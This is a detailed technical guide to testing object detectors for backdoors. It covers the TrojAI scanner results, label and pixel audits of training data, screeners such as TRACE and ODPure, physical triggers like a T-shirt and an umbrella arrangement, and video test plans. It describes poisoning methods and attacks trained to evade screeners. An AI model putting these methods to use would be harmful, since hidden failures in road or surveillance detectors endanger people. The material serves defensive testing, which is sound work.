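The check can also fail on Faster R-CNN. Scene-level attacks such as SPONGE tamper with both the position and the class of boxes, so the two parts may remain consistent. For SPONGE, the method's ROC-AUC was 0.00 on both datasets because the backdoored models had lower inconsistency scores than the clean ones. Reversing the rule would have separated them perfectly, but the original rule worked well for GMA on VOC, with a ROC-AUC of 0.91. A tester would therefore need to know the attack to choose the right rule.

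### How TrojAI tested scanners

A fair test of a scanner needs many models that its developers have not seen. TrojAI's organisers divided their models, about half of them poisoned, into three sets. Contestants received the training set with the answers. They submitted their scanners as software packages, which NIST ran offline on a hidden test set whose models the contestants could not inspect by hand. In the first object-detection round, each scanner had ten minutes per model.

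Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so they could gradually tune a scanner to the hidden models using only its scores. The organisers kept a third set of models as a holdout to check for this. Anyone comparing scanners privately should also keep a holdout set and choose thresholds before opening it.

The contest's two main scores were ROC-AUC, which measures only how well a scanner ranks the models, and cross-entropy, which measures how accurate its probabilities are. If a scanner assigns a clean model a 90 percent chance of being poisoned, its cross-entropy loss on that model is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. Always answering 50 percent gives an average loss of 0.69, and the programme's early goal was half of that. A wrong answer given with complete certainty has an infinite loss, so contestants learned to avoid extreme probabilities. The organisers eventually made ROC-AUC the main score because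 teams were spending so much time adjusting probabilities. But a customer needs a yes or no for one model, and a good ROC-AUC doesn't show whether the chosen threshold will work.

The two object-detection rounds differed greatly in difficulty:

| | Round 10, August 2022 | Round 13, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Public training models | 144 | 121 |
| Hidden test models | 144 | 185 |
| Attack effects | Misclassification, disappearance | The same two, plus generation and moved boxes |
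| ODSCAN, ROC-AUC | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Best other entry, ROC-AUC | 0.963 | 0.763 |
| ODSCAN, cross-entropy | 0.212 | 0.283 |
| Best other entry, cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.585 |

Reese and colleagues note that ODSCAN's developers won round 10 with a customised version of it. All the models in that round were trained on COCO and had one of two designs, which made it easier to learn what poisoned weights look like. Round 13 had more datasets and designs, and the best weight-analysis method had a ROC-AUC of just 0.694, according to Cheng, Shen and colleagues. A scanner's score on a set of similar models is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a mixed set.

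#### Which models were hard to scan

Reese and colleagues also analysed which properties of a model affected the scanners' accuracy. For round 10, they used 70 submissions from ten teams, and every submission had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. The submissions correctly flagged 66.7 percent of models with a misclassification trigger. Together with the paper's other figures, this implies that the submissions also caught about 93 percent of models with a disappearance trigger and wrongly flagged about 13 percent of clean models. Misclassification triggers may be harder to find because a scanner must also identify the target class.

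The effect of trigger size is unclear. The submissions correctly classified 89 percent of models whose triggers covered less than 6 percent of the object and 78 percent of those with larger triggers, yet the report concludes that larger triggers make detection easier. Only about 11 models had the smaller triggers, too few to settle whether larger triggers make detection easier or harder.

In round 13, only one team's submissions met the same standard. To see where other teams had trouble, Reese and colleagues added five weaker submissions from two more teams. Together, the 15 submissions were right about 79 percent of models with a clean mAP of at least 0.66 and 90 percent of models below that. In round 10, by contrast, models with higher clean accuracy had been easier to judge. Reese and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from measuring accuracy on the validation set in one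 round and the test set in the other. The round 13 submissions were also right less often about models with fewer than six classes (73 percent) than about the rest (83 percent).

The detector's design made little difference in either round. But most of the other properties varied together, so the analysis can't show which of them caused a scanner to fail.

Trigger inversion also has limits that these rounds did not fully test. Reese and colleagues list complex triggers, multiple triggers that share a target class, and triggers that look like ordinary image content. They also describe GRASP, a training technique that hides a backdoor from gradient-based searches without weakening the attack.

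### Patterns that nobody planted

A scanner may find a pattern that reliably fools a detector even if nobody planted a backdoor, for at least three reasons. The detector may be bad at recognising the source class, so almost any patch causes an error. The pattern may be an adversarial patch that exploits the model's general sensitivity to unusual pixels. Or the detector may have learned a natural trojan, a shortcut in ordinary training data that works like a trigger.

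*Training with More Confidence* (2022) describes natural trojans as arising when a strong pattern in the training images goes with one label. For example, if nearly every bus in a dataset carries the same company's logo, a detector may learn to report a bus wherever it sees the logo. An attacker who notices this could put the logo on a car to have it detected as a bus, without ever touching the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compares such weaknesses to ordinary software bugs and proposes that they are widespread in normally trained models.

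False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. To reduce them, the organisers tried to make their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial patches as was reasonable. Ordinary commercial detectors may not have been trained as carefully, so a scanner's false-alarm rate could be higher on them than in the contest.

One TrojAI tool, Ex-Ray, tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones in image classifiers. It finds the smallest set of internal values that, when swapped between images of two classes, also swaps the model's classifications. It then does the same for images of the source class with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger is probably natural, meaning that it consists of features that normally distinguish the classes, such as a small red octagon that makes the model classify lorries as stop signs. Adding Ex-Ray improved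 the accuracy of a scanner called ABS by 17 to 41 percent.

Testing the recovered pattern like any known trigger shows whether it is dangerous. To judge whether someone planted it, the tester should repeat the whole search on the reference models. Testing only the recovered pattern on them is not enough, because an adversarial patch made for one model often fails on another. If the search finds equally small and effective patterns for the same classes in the reference models, sabotage is a poor explanation for the recovered pattern.

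A pattern that turns up only in the suspect detector is stronger evidence of a backdoor, but the detector may just have learned a different shortcut from its training images. Finding the same pattern alongside wrong labels in the training data would support an accusation of poisoning much better.

### How often a flagged model is really poisoned

Half the models in TrojAI had backdoors. The share is probably much smaller among models that a company downloads or buys, so an alarm on one of those models is more likely to be false.

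Suppose a company scans 1,000 detectors, of which 10 are poisoned, using a scanner with ODSCAN's rates from its main comparison. It flags 95.35 percent of the poisoned models, or nine or ten of them. It also flags 5.88 percent of the 990 clean ones, or about 58. Of the 68 or so flagged models, only 14 percent are really poisoned. With the same scanner and other shares of poisoned models, the results are:

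| Poisoned models among those scanned | Flagged models that are poisoned | Unflagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 64% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.005% |

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it appears to come from 8 errors on 136 clean models, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 11 percent. If 1 percent of models are poisoned, the share of flagged models that are poisoned could be anywhere from 8 to 24 percent. Differences between contest models and commercial ones add further uncertainty. Even a scanner with no false alarms on 18 clean models could have a false-alarm rate as high as 15 percent.

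The low figures in the last column apply only if the poisoned models resemble those in the contest. If an attacker uses a method that the scanner cannot detect, such as the low-confidence backdoor that evaded Django, a clean result barely changes the probability that the model is poisoned.

A second scanner can help sort the flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, a model flagged by both would have a 73 percent chance of being poisoned, up from 14 percent with one scanner. Two trigger-inversion tools are unlikely to be independent, because both can find the same natural trojan. Combining one with DistScan, which examines clean images, should give more independent evidence, but testers can confirm this only by running both on the same clean models and counting how often both flag the same one.

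## Checking training data and incoming images for triggers

A model scanner evaluates a detector as a whole, while audits and screeners check individual images. An audit looks for poisoned images in the training data, and a screener looks for triggers in the images that a deployed detector receives. An audit can take days and discard some good images without much harm, but a screener has to process images as fast as the camera supplies them, and each false alarm may interrupt the product.

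### What an auditor can see in the labels

The four attacks of Chan and colleagues leave different traces in the training data:

| Attack | Images altered | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification of one object | 30% | Cars and dogs labelled as people, with a patch in the corner of each box |
| Misclassification of all objects | 30% | The same wrong labels, with one patch in the corner of the image |
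| Disappearance | 20% | People without boxes, each with a patch |
| Generation | 10% | "Person" boxes around nothing but a patch, all 30 by 60 pixels |

Cheng and colleagues argue that a human inspector would easily notice when the number of labelled objects doesn't match the picture. Counting objects works for disappearance and generation attacks, but misclassification attacks leave the number of boxes unchanged, so the auditor also has to check the classes. The auditor can automate both checks by running a trusted detector on the training images and building a confusion matrix that compares its boxes with the labels. Sorting the labelled boxes by width and height would expose hundreds of identical ones.

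A small random sample is enough to find heavy poisoning in a large public dataset, even if, as Liezenga and colleagues assume, nobody will inspect every image. If 10 percent of the dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 29 images has a 95 percent chance of including at least one poisoned image, by the same calculation as for rare attack successes.

Auditors need to sample rare classes separately. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues put a patch on every hair drier in COCO's training set, which altered only 0.16 percent of the images. An auditor would need to check about 1,870 random images for a 95 percent chance of seeing one with the patch, but would see the same patch in every one of a handful of hair-drier images.

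### Poison that label checks miss

The hair-drier attack changes no labels, so every bounding box passes a label check. The detector learns to associate the patch with hair driers and then detects a hair drier where the patch appears. Across four detectors, the attack succeeded for 91.9 to 99.1 percent of triggers.

Cheng and colleagues' disappearance attack also keeps the labels correct, because it puts the patches in the background, outside every labelled box. Poisoning 5 percent of the images made 92.6 percent of triggered objects disappear from YOLOv3's output, and poisoning 1 percent made 43.9 percent disappear. The only visible trace is the repeated patch, which can be faint. When every training image was poisoned, blending the patches half and half with the background lowered the success rate only from 99.5 to 98.7 percent.

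An attacker can also change the labels without altering the images. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a "clean-image" attack whose trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella. According to the paper's *Supplementary Material*, the attacker selects photographs that contain the combination and falsifies their labels. A search for strange patches won't find this attack, so the auditor has to compare label errors across combinations of classes. If 2 percent of people lack boxes overall but 60 percent lack them in photographs with umbrellas, someone may have planted such a trigger.

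### A trial with military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tested how well poisoning works on a small dataset of their own, with 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They used a version of Chan and colleagues' attack in which one patch should turn every object in the image into a military truck. They fine-tuned two YOLO detectors on the poisoned data, with nine patch sizes from 10 to 50 pixels. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall on clean images:

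| Detector | Images poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

The success rates are weak evidence of the patch's effect, because Liezenga and colleagues found that in many cases the detectors mistook objects for trucks about as often, or even more often, on clean images. The detectors had apparently learned from the wrong labels that many vehicles are trucks, with or without a patch. An ordinary test on correctly labelled images would reveal this damage. The result doesn't show that military detectors resist backdoors in general, because the dataset was small and the trial covered only one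 kind of attack.

### Searching the images for patches

For attacks that leave no trace in the labels, an auditor can search the pixels. Liezenga and colleagues developed AutoDetect for this purpose. It needs no access to the detector and works in four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on ordinary photographs.
2. Rebuild a small set of clean images, measure the error at each pixel, and average the errors over every square of 25 by 25 pixels. Fit a normal distribution to these averages.
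3. Do the same for each suspect image and find its worst square.
4. Flag the image if that square's error is above a chosen percentile of the distribution, such as the 95th.

The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so a patch produces a large error. For the military images, 99 clean images were enough for the second step. The 95th percentile refers to single squares, but an image of 320 by 320 pixels has almost 88,000 overlapping squares, and only the worst one counts. The percentile therefore does not imply a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and the auditor has to measure the actual rate on other clean images.

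The test sets contained each image twice, once clean and once with a 25-pixel patch. These are the ROC-AUC values, this time for images instead of models:

| Method | COCO | VOC | Military vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| PAD, which locates adversarial patches | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM, from industrial inspection | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |

AutoDetect's results depend heavily on patch size. On COCO, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.802 for 20-pixel patches and to 0.527, close to chance, for 15-pixel patches. Using 15-pixel squares raised the score for 15-pixel patches to 0.831. An auditor who doesn't know the patch size should run AutoDetect with several square sizes.

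On VOC, AutoDetect classified 95 percent of images correctly in a test where half the images were poisoned. If it had a 5 percent error rate on both clean and poisoned images, and only 100 of 10,000 training images were poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. Discarding all 590 would do little harm unless they included most of the examples of a rare class. The five remaining poisoned images may be too few to plant a backdoor, but Liezenga and colleagues did not test this by retraining a detector on filtered data.

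### Detector Cleanse and the entropy of each box

Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse in 2022 to screen images while a detector is in use. For each predicted box, the method blends in pieces of 100 clean objects, one at a time, and records the class probabilities. It then calculates their entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is low when one class dominates. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.03.

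Detector Cleanse blends other objects into each detected box and flags the image if any box's average entropy is too far above or below the normal value. Blending a dog into a real car, for example, should make the detector less certain. If a trigger causes the "person" label, the detector should stay certain despite the blending, so the entropy remains unusually low. Disappearance triggers should make the entropy unusually high because they weaken the correct class.

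Chan and colleagues tested 500 clean and 500 triggered VOC images with Faster R-CNN. At the middle of three thresholds, accuracy was 91.0 percent for generation attacks, 88.6 percent for single-object misclassification, 87.3 percent for disappearance and 82.6 percent for misclassification of all objects.

For the generation attack, the paper gives a false-alarm rate of 4.9 percent and a miss rate of 4.1 percent. These rates and the accuracy add up to exactly 100 percent, which suggests that both rates are shares of all 1,000 images. If so, Detector Cleanse flagged 9.8 percent of the clean images and missed 8.2 percent of the triggered ones.

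Zhang, Wang and colleagues later measured worse results, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.633 to 0.657 on COCO with three detectors. They rebuilt the method from its description because no official code was public, so their version may account for part of the difference.

### TRACE and the stability of detections

Zhang, Wang and colleagues' own screener, TRACE, also needs only the detector's output. It makes two kinds of change to each image.

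To find triggers that create false objects, TRACE blends faint background pictures over the whole image and measures how much the confidence of each box varies. The detector's confidence in a real object depends partly on the surroundings, so its confidence in a car may fall when a picture of a volcano is blended over the road. Its confidence in a false object created by a trigger barely changes, so TRACE treats an unusually stable box as suspicious.

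Disappearance triggers hide objects from the detector, which leaves no box to measure. To find these triggers, TRACE pastes clean stop signs at random positions in the image. Detectors normally recognise stop signs almost anywhere, but their confidence in the sign drops sharply near a disappearance trigger. If the sign covers the trigger completely, the detector recognises the sign again and may also detect the hidden object. Large variation in the sign's confidence between positions is therefore suspicious. TRACE combines the two measurements into one score.

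Real stop signs can be mistaken for triggers because their detection confidence is just as stable. TRACE therefore compares each stable object with a reference picture of its class and ignores the object if the two look alike. Someone testing a road detector should include plenty of clean signs to check that this filter works.

These are the ROC-AUC values on COCO:

| Attack | TRACE, YOLOv5 | TRACE, DETR | Detector Cleanse, YOLOv5 |
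|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.913 | 0.825 | 0.650 |
| Disappearance | 0.880 | 0.857 | 0.692 |
| Misclassification of one object | 0.932 | 0.777 | 0.590 |
| Misclassification of all objects | 0.924 | 0.846 | 0.608 |
| Clean-image disappearance | 0.817 | 0.756 | 0.662 |

TRACE did better in every row, but the researchers included only backdoors with success rates above 90 percent. Weaker ones may be harder to detect. The recommended settings, 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of stop signs, require 80 extra detector runs per image. Checking every frame from a camera that records 30 frames per second would require 2,400 extra runs every second.

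### ODPure and repaired images

ODPure, by Zeng and colleagues, tries to repair every image rather than discard suspicious frames, which would briefly leave a car without detections. It makes 45 damaged copies of each image by applying 15 effects, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. An image-restoration model repairs the copies, and the detector runs on each repaired copy. ODPure then groups nearby boxes of the same class, discards groups with fewer than ten boxes, and keeps the most confident box from each remaining group.

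The idea is that real objects survive in many copies, while the trigger stops working in most of them. These are the results on triggered COCO images:

| Attack and detector | ASR, before and after | mAP, before and after | mAP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, YOLOv5 | 94.6% to 1.5% | 0.4 to 52.0 | 52.8 |
| Misclassification, Faster R-CNN | 91.9% to 16.3% | 6.3 to 47.0 | 49.7 |
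| Disappearance, YOLOv5 | 99.9% to 25.4% | 52.4 to 54.1 | 54.0 |
| Disappearance, Faster R-CNN | 81.7% to 28.0% | 50.3 to 51.4 | 50.9 |
| Generation, YOLOv5 | 99.8% to 0.0% | 52.8 to 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Generation, Faster R-CNN | 95.4% to 0.0% | 49.1 to 49.5 | 48.9 |

For the disappearance attack on YOLOv5, mAP was slightly higher on repaired images than on clean ones, but the attack still succeeded on a quarter of its targets. The perfect results for the generation attack may be partly due to its smaller trigger, which was 15 pixels instead of the 29 used for the other attacks.

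Zeng and colleagues report mAP after repair only for triggered images, so the effect on normal use is uncertain. A tester should run ODPure on images without triggers and compare the objects found in each class and size group. ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card. At that rate, an hour of video at 30 frames per second would take almost 19 days, so for now ODPure suits offline checks better than use in a moving car.

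### Evaluating a screener

The plain, control-patch and triggered images from the earlier tests can also measure a screener's errors. Suppose a tester runs one on the invented road detector's 300 stop signs:

| Images (invented) | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 300 | 6 |
| Grey square | 300 | 24 |
| Yellow square, attack succeeds | 240 | 204 |
| Yellow square, attack fails | 60 | 21 |

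The screener misses 36 of the 240 successful attacks, or 15 percent. If the car handles every flagged image safely, the attack's success rate falls from 80 to 12 percent. Counting all 75 unflagged signs with yellow squares as misses would give a miss rate of 25 percent, but the trigger had no effect on 39 of them.

AutoDetect's false-alarm rate is 2 percent on plain images and 8 percent on images with a harmless grey square. The second figure matters on streets with many stickers, because AutoDetect looks for unusual patches whether or not the detector reacts to them, so it may flag many harmless ones. This is useful in a training-data audit but could be a nuisance on a live camera.

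The tester should set the threshold on separate clean images, then try kinds of trigger the screener's developers did not use. *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses interactions between physical objects as triggers. Such tests can expose complete failures. SCALE-UP, a screener borrowed from image classification, had ROC-AUC values of only 0.28 to 0.37 on COCO for the clean-image attack, so it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones. The tester should also report results separately for each attack effect, since an average could hide a failure to detect disappearance attacks.

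#### False alarms per hour

The number of false alarms per hour is the frame rate × 3,600 × the false-alarm rate. A camera with 30 frames per second produces 108,000 images an hour:

| False-alarm rate per image | Alarms per hour, 30 frames per second | Alarms per hour, screening one frame per second |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | 10,584 | 353 |
| 2% | 2,160 | 72 |
| 0.1% | 108 | 3.6 |
| 0.001% | 1.1 | 0.04 |

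If a check raises no false alarms on 500 clean images, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.6 percent. At 30 frames per second, that could still mean almost 650 false alarms an hour. To show with the same confidence that there is at most one an hour, the tester would need about 324,000 independent clean images without a false alarm. Consecutive frames are not independent, and one harmless sign in view for three seconds could cause 90 alarms, so the tester should also count separate incidents.

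#### Attackers who know the screener

An attacker who controls training can teach a detector to behave normally under the screener's checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this against TRACE by adding a training penalty when triggered and clean images gave different measurements. With the strongest penalty, TRACE's ROC-AUC fell to between 0.594 and 0.620, while the attacks still succeeded 58.3 to 73.3 percent of the time. With a weaker penalty, the disappearance attack succeeded 75.2 percent of the time and the ROC-AUC was 0.576.

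The researchers describe these attacks as failures because evading TRACE lowered their success rates. That seems to overrate TRACE, since it does little better than guessing against these attacks, and a car that misses three out of four pedestrians when the trigger is present is still dangerous.

A simpler trigger can sometimes get past ODPure. Zeng and colleagues tested it with a plain white square, which survives blur and noise better than a chessboard. On COCO, the misclassification attack still succeeded 62.3 percent of the time with YOLOv5 and 70.9 percent with Faster R-CNN. They write that ODPure cuts success rates for this trigger by over 60 percent, but their detailed results show cuts of only 22 to 56 percent. The yellow square on the invented stop signs is also a plain patch, so ODPure's results with chessboards may not apply to it.

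## Tests with physical triggers and video

A yellow square pasted onto a photograph has exactly the intended colour, but changing light, the lens or the sensor can alter how a real sticky note appears in the image enough to weaken the backdoor. Real objects and cameras also move, so a failure may last a single frame or several seconds. Testers therefore need video of the real trigger and a way to score the detector's performance over time.

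### How a camera changes the trigger

Suppose the invented road detector receives images 1,280 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view. The car drives at 50 km/h past a stop sign 75 cm wide that stands 3 metres to the side, and each exposure lasts a hundredth of a second. The sticky note is a tenth as wide as the sign:

| Distance | Width of sign | Width of note | Sideways motion blur |
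|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21 pixels | 2 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| 20 m | 42 pixels | 4 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| 10 m | 83 pixels | 8 pixels | 4.6 pixels |

At 40 metres the note covers too few pixels to show much of a pattern. At 10 metres it is large enough, but the blur is more than half its width. The trigger may therefore work best somewhere in between, and a test at only one distance could miss that.

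Colour is just as hard to control. Printers cannot reproduce some of the bright colours a screen can show, and street lamps can tint the ones they do reproduce. At night, a stop sign's reflective surface sends headlight beams back to the car, while a square yellow paper note scatters them, so the note may look dark. A flat patch also looks half as wide when seen from 60 degrees to the side, and a fold in a shirt can hide part of a logo.

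Attackers can prepare for these changes. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) describes a trigger that scales with the object to imitate distance, and a training method that exposes the detector to severe image disturbances. It reports that the attack works in digital, virtual and real settings. A backdoor trained this way could still succeed in front of a camera even if a simple patch fails.

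### From pasted squares to real signs

In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied how well backdoors trained with digital triggers carry over to real traffic signs and vehicles. *BadDet+* reports that the study found such attacks generalised poorly. Doan and colleagues' method, Morph, adds images of objects with physical triggers to empty parts of the training photographs. Their real-world clips show eight kinds of sign detected as a 110 km/h sign, and cars detected as motorcycles. The project page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, also shows six kinds of sign going undetected. The clips show that the attack can work outdoors, but they were chosen as demonstrations, so they don't show how often it works.

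The same team released the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), which *BadDet+* used for a larger comparison. It trained detectors on MTSD street photographs with a digital blue square, then tested them on unseen MTSD images and on PTSD's real signs with physical triggers. These are the disappearance rates for fixed trigger positions:

| Attack | Detector | Digital trigger, MTSD | Physical trigger, PTSD |
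|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet+ | FCOS | 93.77% | 59.59% |
| BadDet+ | Faster R-CNN | 94.90% | 61.95% |
| BadDet+ | DINO | 97.75% | 85.16% |
| BadDet+ | YOLOv5 | 92.95% | 65.56% |
| UBA | FCOS | 61.91% | 15.37% |
| UBA | DINO | 27.99% | 27.13% |

With physical triggers, BadDet+ kept about two-thirds of its digital success rate on FCOS, and UBA kept a quarter. On DINO, UBA kept nearly all of its digital rate. A tester therefore can't estimate the physical rate by multiplying the digital one by a standard factor.

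A higher digital rate does not always mean a higher physical rate either. *BadDet+* tested its own attack with random trigger positions. Compared with the rates in the table, its disappearance rates were lower in digital tests on all four detectors but higher in physical tests on three of them.

The two datasets contain different signs, so the trigger's medium may not explain the whole 33-point fall. Differences in size, angle and lighting could account for much of it. PTSD signs may also be easier to detect, which would leave fewer ordinary misses to count as disappearances, but this can explain only a little of the fall for Faster R-CNN. Ordinary misses by that detector were probably rare on both datasets, since only 4.04 percent of signs disappeared on MTSD and 0.53 percent on PTSD under the much weaker UBA attack.

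Misclassification attacks carried over better, at least by ASR. The ASR of Chan and colleagues' attack on Faster R-CNN fell only from 95.74 to 94.06 percent, and Morph's ASR on FCOS rose from 59.98 to 76.71 percent. The rise is another sign that the datasets differ in more than the trigger.

The attack looks weaker when correct detections are also counted. For BadDet+'s misclassification attack on FCOS, ASR fell only from 96.41 to 85.16 percent, but TDR rose from 6.75 to 44.41 percent. The detector therefore gave both the correct label and the attacker's target label to at least about 30 percent of the real signs.

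A good physical trigger can work nearly as well in real scenes as on digital datasets. Yin et al. (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, used temperature as the trigger to attack detectors that rely on thermal infrared cameras. Their attack succeeded up to 98.21 percent of the time on digital datasets and up to 98.38 percent at a real intersection and car park. Both figures are best results rather than matched averages.

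### A T-shirt in 19 videos

Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, trained detectors to miss people wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which cost about $3.50 online. They added 552 photographs to the VOC training data and left out the bounding boxes of people in the blue shirt. They kept the boxes of people in black or yellow versions, so the detectors had to learn the colour and the bear together. Fifty of the photographs showed difficult conditions, such as poor light and long distances.

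They then filmed 19 videos with about 11,800 frames. The people who wore the trigger in the videos were not in the training photographs, and neither were the red and grey shirts that served as look-alikes. For three of the four detection algorithms, these are the average shares of frames in which the wearer disappeared:

| Setting | Clips | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, up to 2 m | 3 | 90.50% | 94.74% | 100% |
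| Corridor with backlight, up to 5 m | 1 | 98.11% | 100% | 91.37% |
| Camera moving around the wearer, up to 1 m | 1 | 100% | 99.76% | 100% |
| Open outdoor area, up to 7 m | 5 | 99.29% | 99.39% | 98.37% |
| Car-park entrance, up to 8 m | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court with over ten people, up to 10 m | 3 | 100% | 99.11% | 100% |

Two further clips, filmed in an indoor crowd of people who did not know about the experiment, gave 100 percent for all three detectors. Distance had little effect up to 10 metres. Both YOLO detectors had their lowest averages on the indoor clips, where the wearer was close but the lighting was poor. Clean tests did not reveal the backdoor, since the person AP of YOLOv3 was 88.70 with it and 89.20 without it.

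Faster R-CNN, the fourth algorithm, was harder to attack. Poisoned photographs alone did not work satisfactorily, but also changing the training process raised the average success rate to as much as 94 percent. If a tester knows only that the supplier controlled training, weak results with poisoned data alone therefore do not rule out a successful attack.

In another clip, three people walk away from the camera, which hides the bear on the front of the shirt. The wearer disappeared in only 0.75 percent of frames, and Ma and colleagues excluded the clip from their averages because the trigger was not visible. That is reasonable, but the same rule has to apply to individual frames within a clip. In an indoor clip, the wearer turns a full circle, and the reported disappearance rate for CenterNet is 100 percent. The paper also reports that the detectors find the wearer when the bear is out of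 view. Both results can be true of CenterNet only if the rate leaves out the frames that show the wearer's back.

The tester should label each frame by whether the trigger is visible, partly covered or hidden. The attack success rate over visible frames measures how well the backdoor works, while the rate over the whole encounter better reflects the danger in real use.

### Triggers made of two ordinary objects

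A patch test cannot find a backdoor that responds to how two objects are arranged. In *CIS-BA*, the trigger is a person under an umbrella. The attacker chooses training photographs in which the left and right edges of the person's box lie within the umbrella's width and the top edge of the person's box lies within the umbrella's height. The attacker then relabels the person as a stop sign or deletes the person's box, and leaves the image unchanged. In COCO's training set, 1,779 photographs (1.5 percent) meet these conditions.

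*CIS-BA* tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on nine videos. In the six with a steady umbrella, the attacks succeeded in 95.70 to 100 percent of frames, with the person up to 17 metres away. In the other three, the umbrella moved in and out of the trigger arrangement. This made it possible to measure the false trigger rate, the share of frames in which both objects are present but not in the required arrangement, and the attack happens anyway:

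| Video | Frames without the relation | YOLOv8, person reported as stop sign | YOLOv8, person disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,292 | 0.78% | 0.31% |
| 8 | 1,090 | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| 9 | 817 | 10.99% | 4.47% |

The average for the first attack is 3.92 percent, but the rate in video 9 is much higher. The errors occurred when the boxes were very close to the limits of the trigger arrangement, so most people would see little difference between the failing frames and the others. The attack also sometimes failed just inside those limits. A tester should therefore move the umbrella gradually from overhead to the side and record the error rate at each offset.

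An untampered detector would rarely label a person as a stop sign, but it might miss a person behind an umbrella. Measuring the false trigger rate for disappearance therefore requires running a reference model on the same frames.

Because the trigger consists of ordinary objects, the clean test set probably contains it already. If the arrangement is as common in COCO's 5,000 validation images as in the training set, about 75 of them show it. The tester can group the errors on clean images by which two classes of object appear next to each other, then look for pairs with an unusually high error rate. Checking mAP alone is not enough, since this attack lowered it by at most 0.9 points. Screening can also miss the trigger. Detector Cleanse flagged only 5 of 30 images with the misclassification trigger and 1 of 30 with the disappearance trigger, possibly because blending in other objects breaks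 up the arrangement.

The Phantom attack by Huo and colleagues is triggered when the boxes of a person and a car overlap enough. The detector then either reports the person as a pizza or does not report the person at all. On COCO images, these two attacks succeeded 81.5 to 89.2 percent of the time with four versions of YOLO. The supplementary material shows both effects outdoors with real cars and pedestrians, but gives no success rate for the outdoor tests. To test for Phantom, testers need to film a person walking in front of a car, behind it and well clear of it, and record how much the boxes overlap in each frame.

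Huo and colleagues also found that Phantom is sensitive to the trigger object's size and position and does not work on detectors without NMS, such as DETR. If a detector can run with or without NMS, a clean result in one mode may therefore not apply to the other.

### Viewpoints that a fixed patch leaves out

A solid object looks different from each side, so a single picture of it is a poor test. *DETOUR* used a mug as the trigger and photographed it from many angles. During training, it pasted these pictures into COCO images at varying sizes and positions. It then compared the mug with the corner patch from its position tests, which it calls BadNets, over six attack effects:

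| Attack | Average ASR, trigger in the usual corner | Average ASR over positions across the image |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 94.37% | 20.54% |
| DETOUR mug | 94.16% | 91.35% |

In the usual corner the attacks look equally dangerous. Only the second test shows that the mug works almost anywhere.

At each position, *DETOUR* used a randomly chosen view of the mug, so its averages cannot show whether the attack fails from some angles. A tester with the real mug could film it on a turntable in 30-degree steps, which gives 12 views. The results for pasted pictures also do not account for shadows, reflections or the camera's processing.

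### Planning the recordings

For the invented stop signs, the tester starts with a basic take: a car approaches the sign at 30 km/h at midday, from 40 metres to 5 metres, with the whole note visible. Each further condition changes one thing:

| Factor | Basic take | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Midday | Low sun behind the sign; night with headlights |
| Angle | Sign faces the road | Sign turned by 30 degrees |
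| Speed | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Cover | Whole note visible | Half the note hidden by a leaf |

This gives six conditions, and distance varies within every take. Changing one factor at a time can miss combined effects, such as blur that matters only at night, so it makes sense to add one take that combines the two worst conditions.

Each condition needs four matched takes: one of the plain sign, and one each with a grey square, a blue square as a harmless look-alike, and the yellow square. The tester films them within a few minutes of each other and changes the order at each place, so that a change in light, such as from a passing cloud, does not always affect the same take. The tester should use the product's own camera and automatic settings, because a phone may sharpen or brighten the picture differently.

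The tester can also paste a digital yellow square onto the frames of the plain take, then compare the digital trigger with the real one on the same sign in nearly the same light. If the digital square works in 80 percent of encounters and the real one in 50 percent, the 30-point difference comes mainly from the print and the camera. The comparison between MTSD and PTSD could not isolate these causes.

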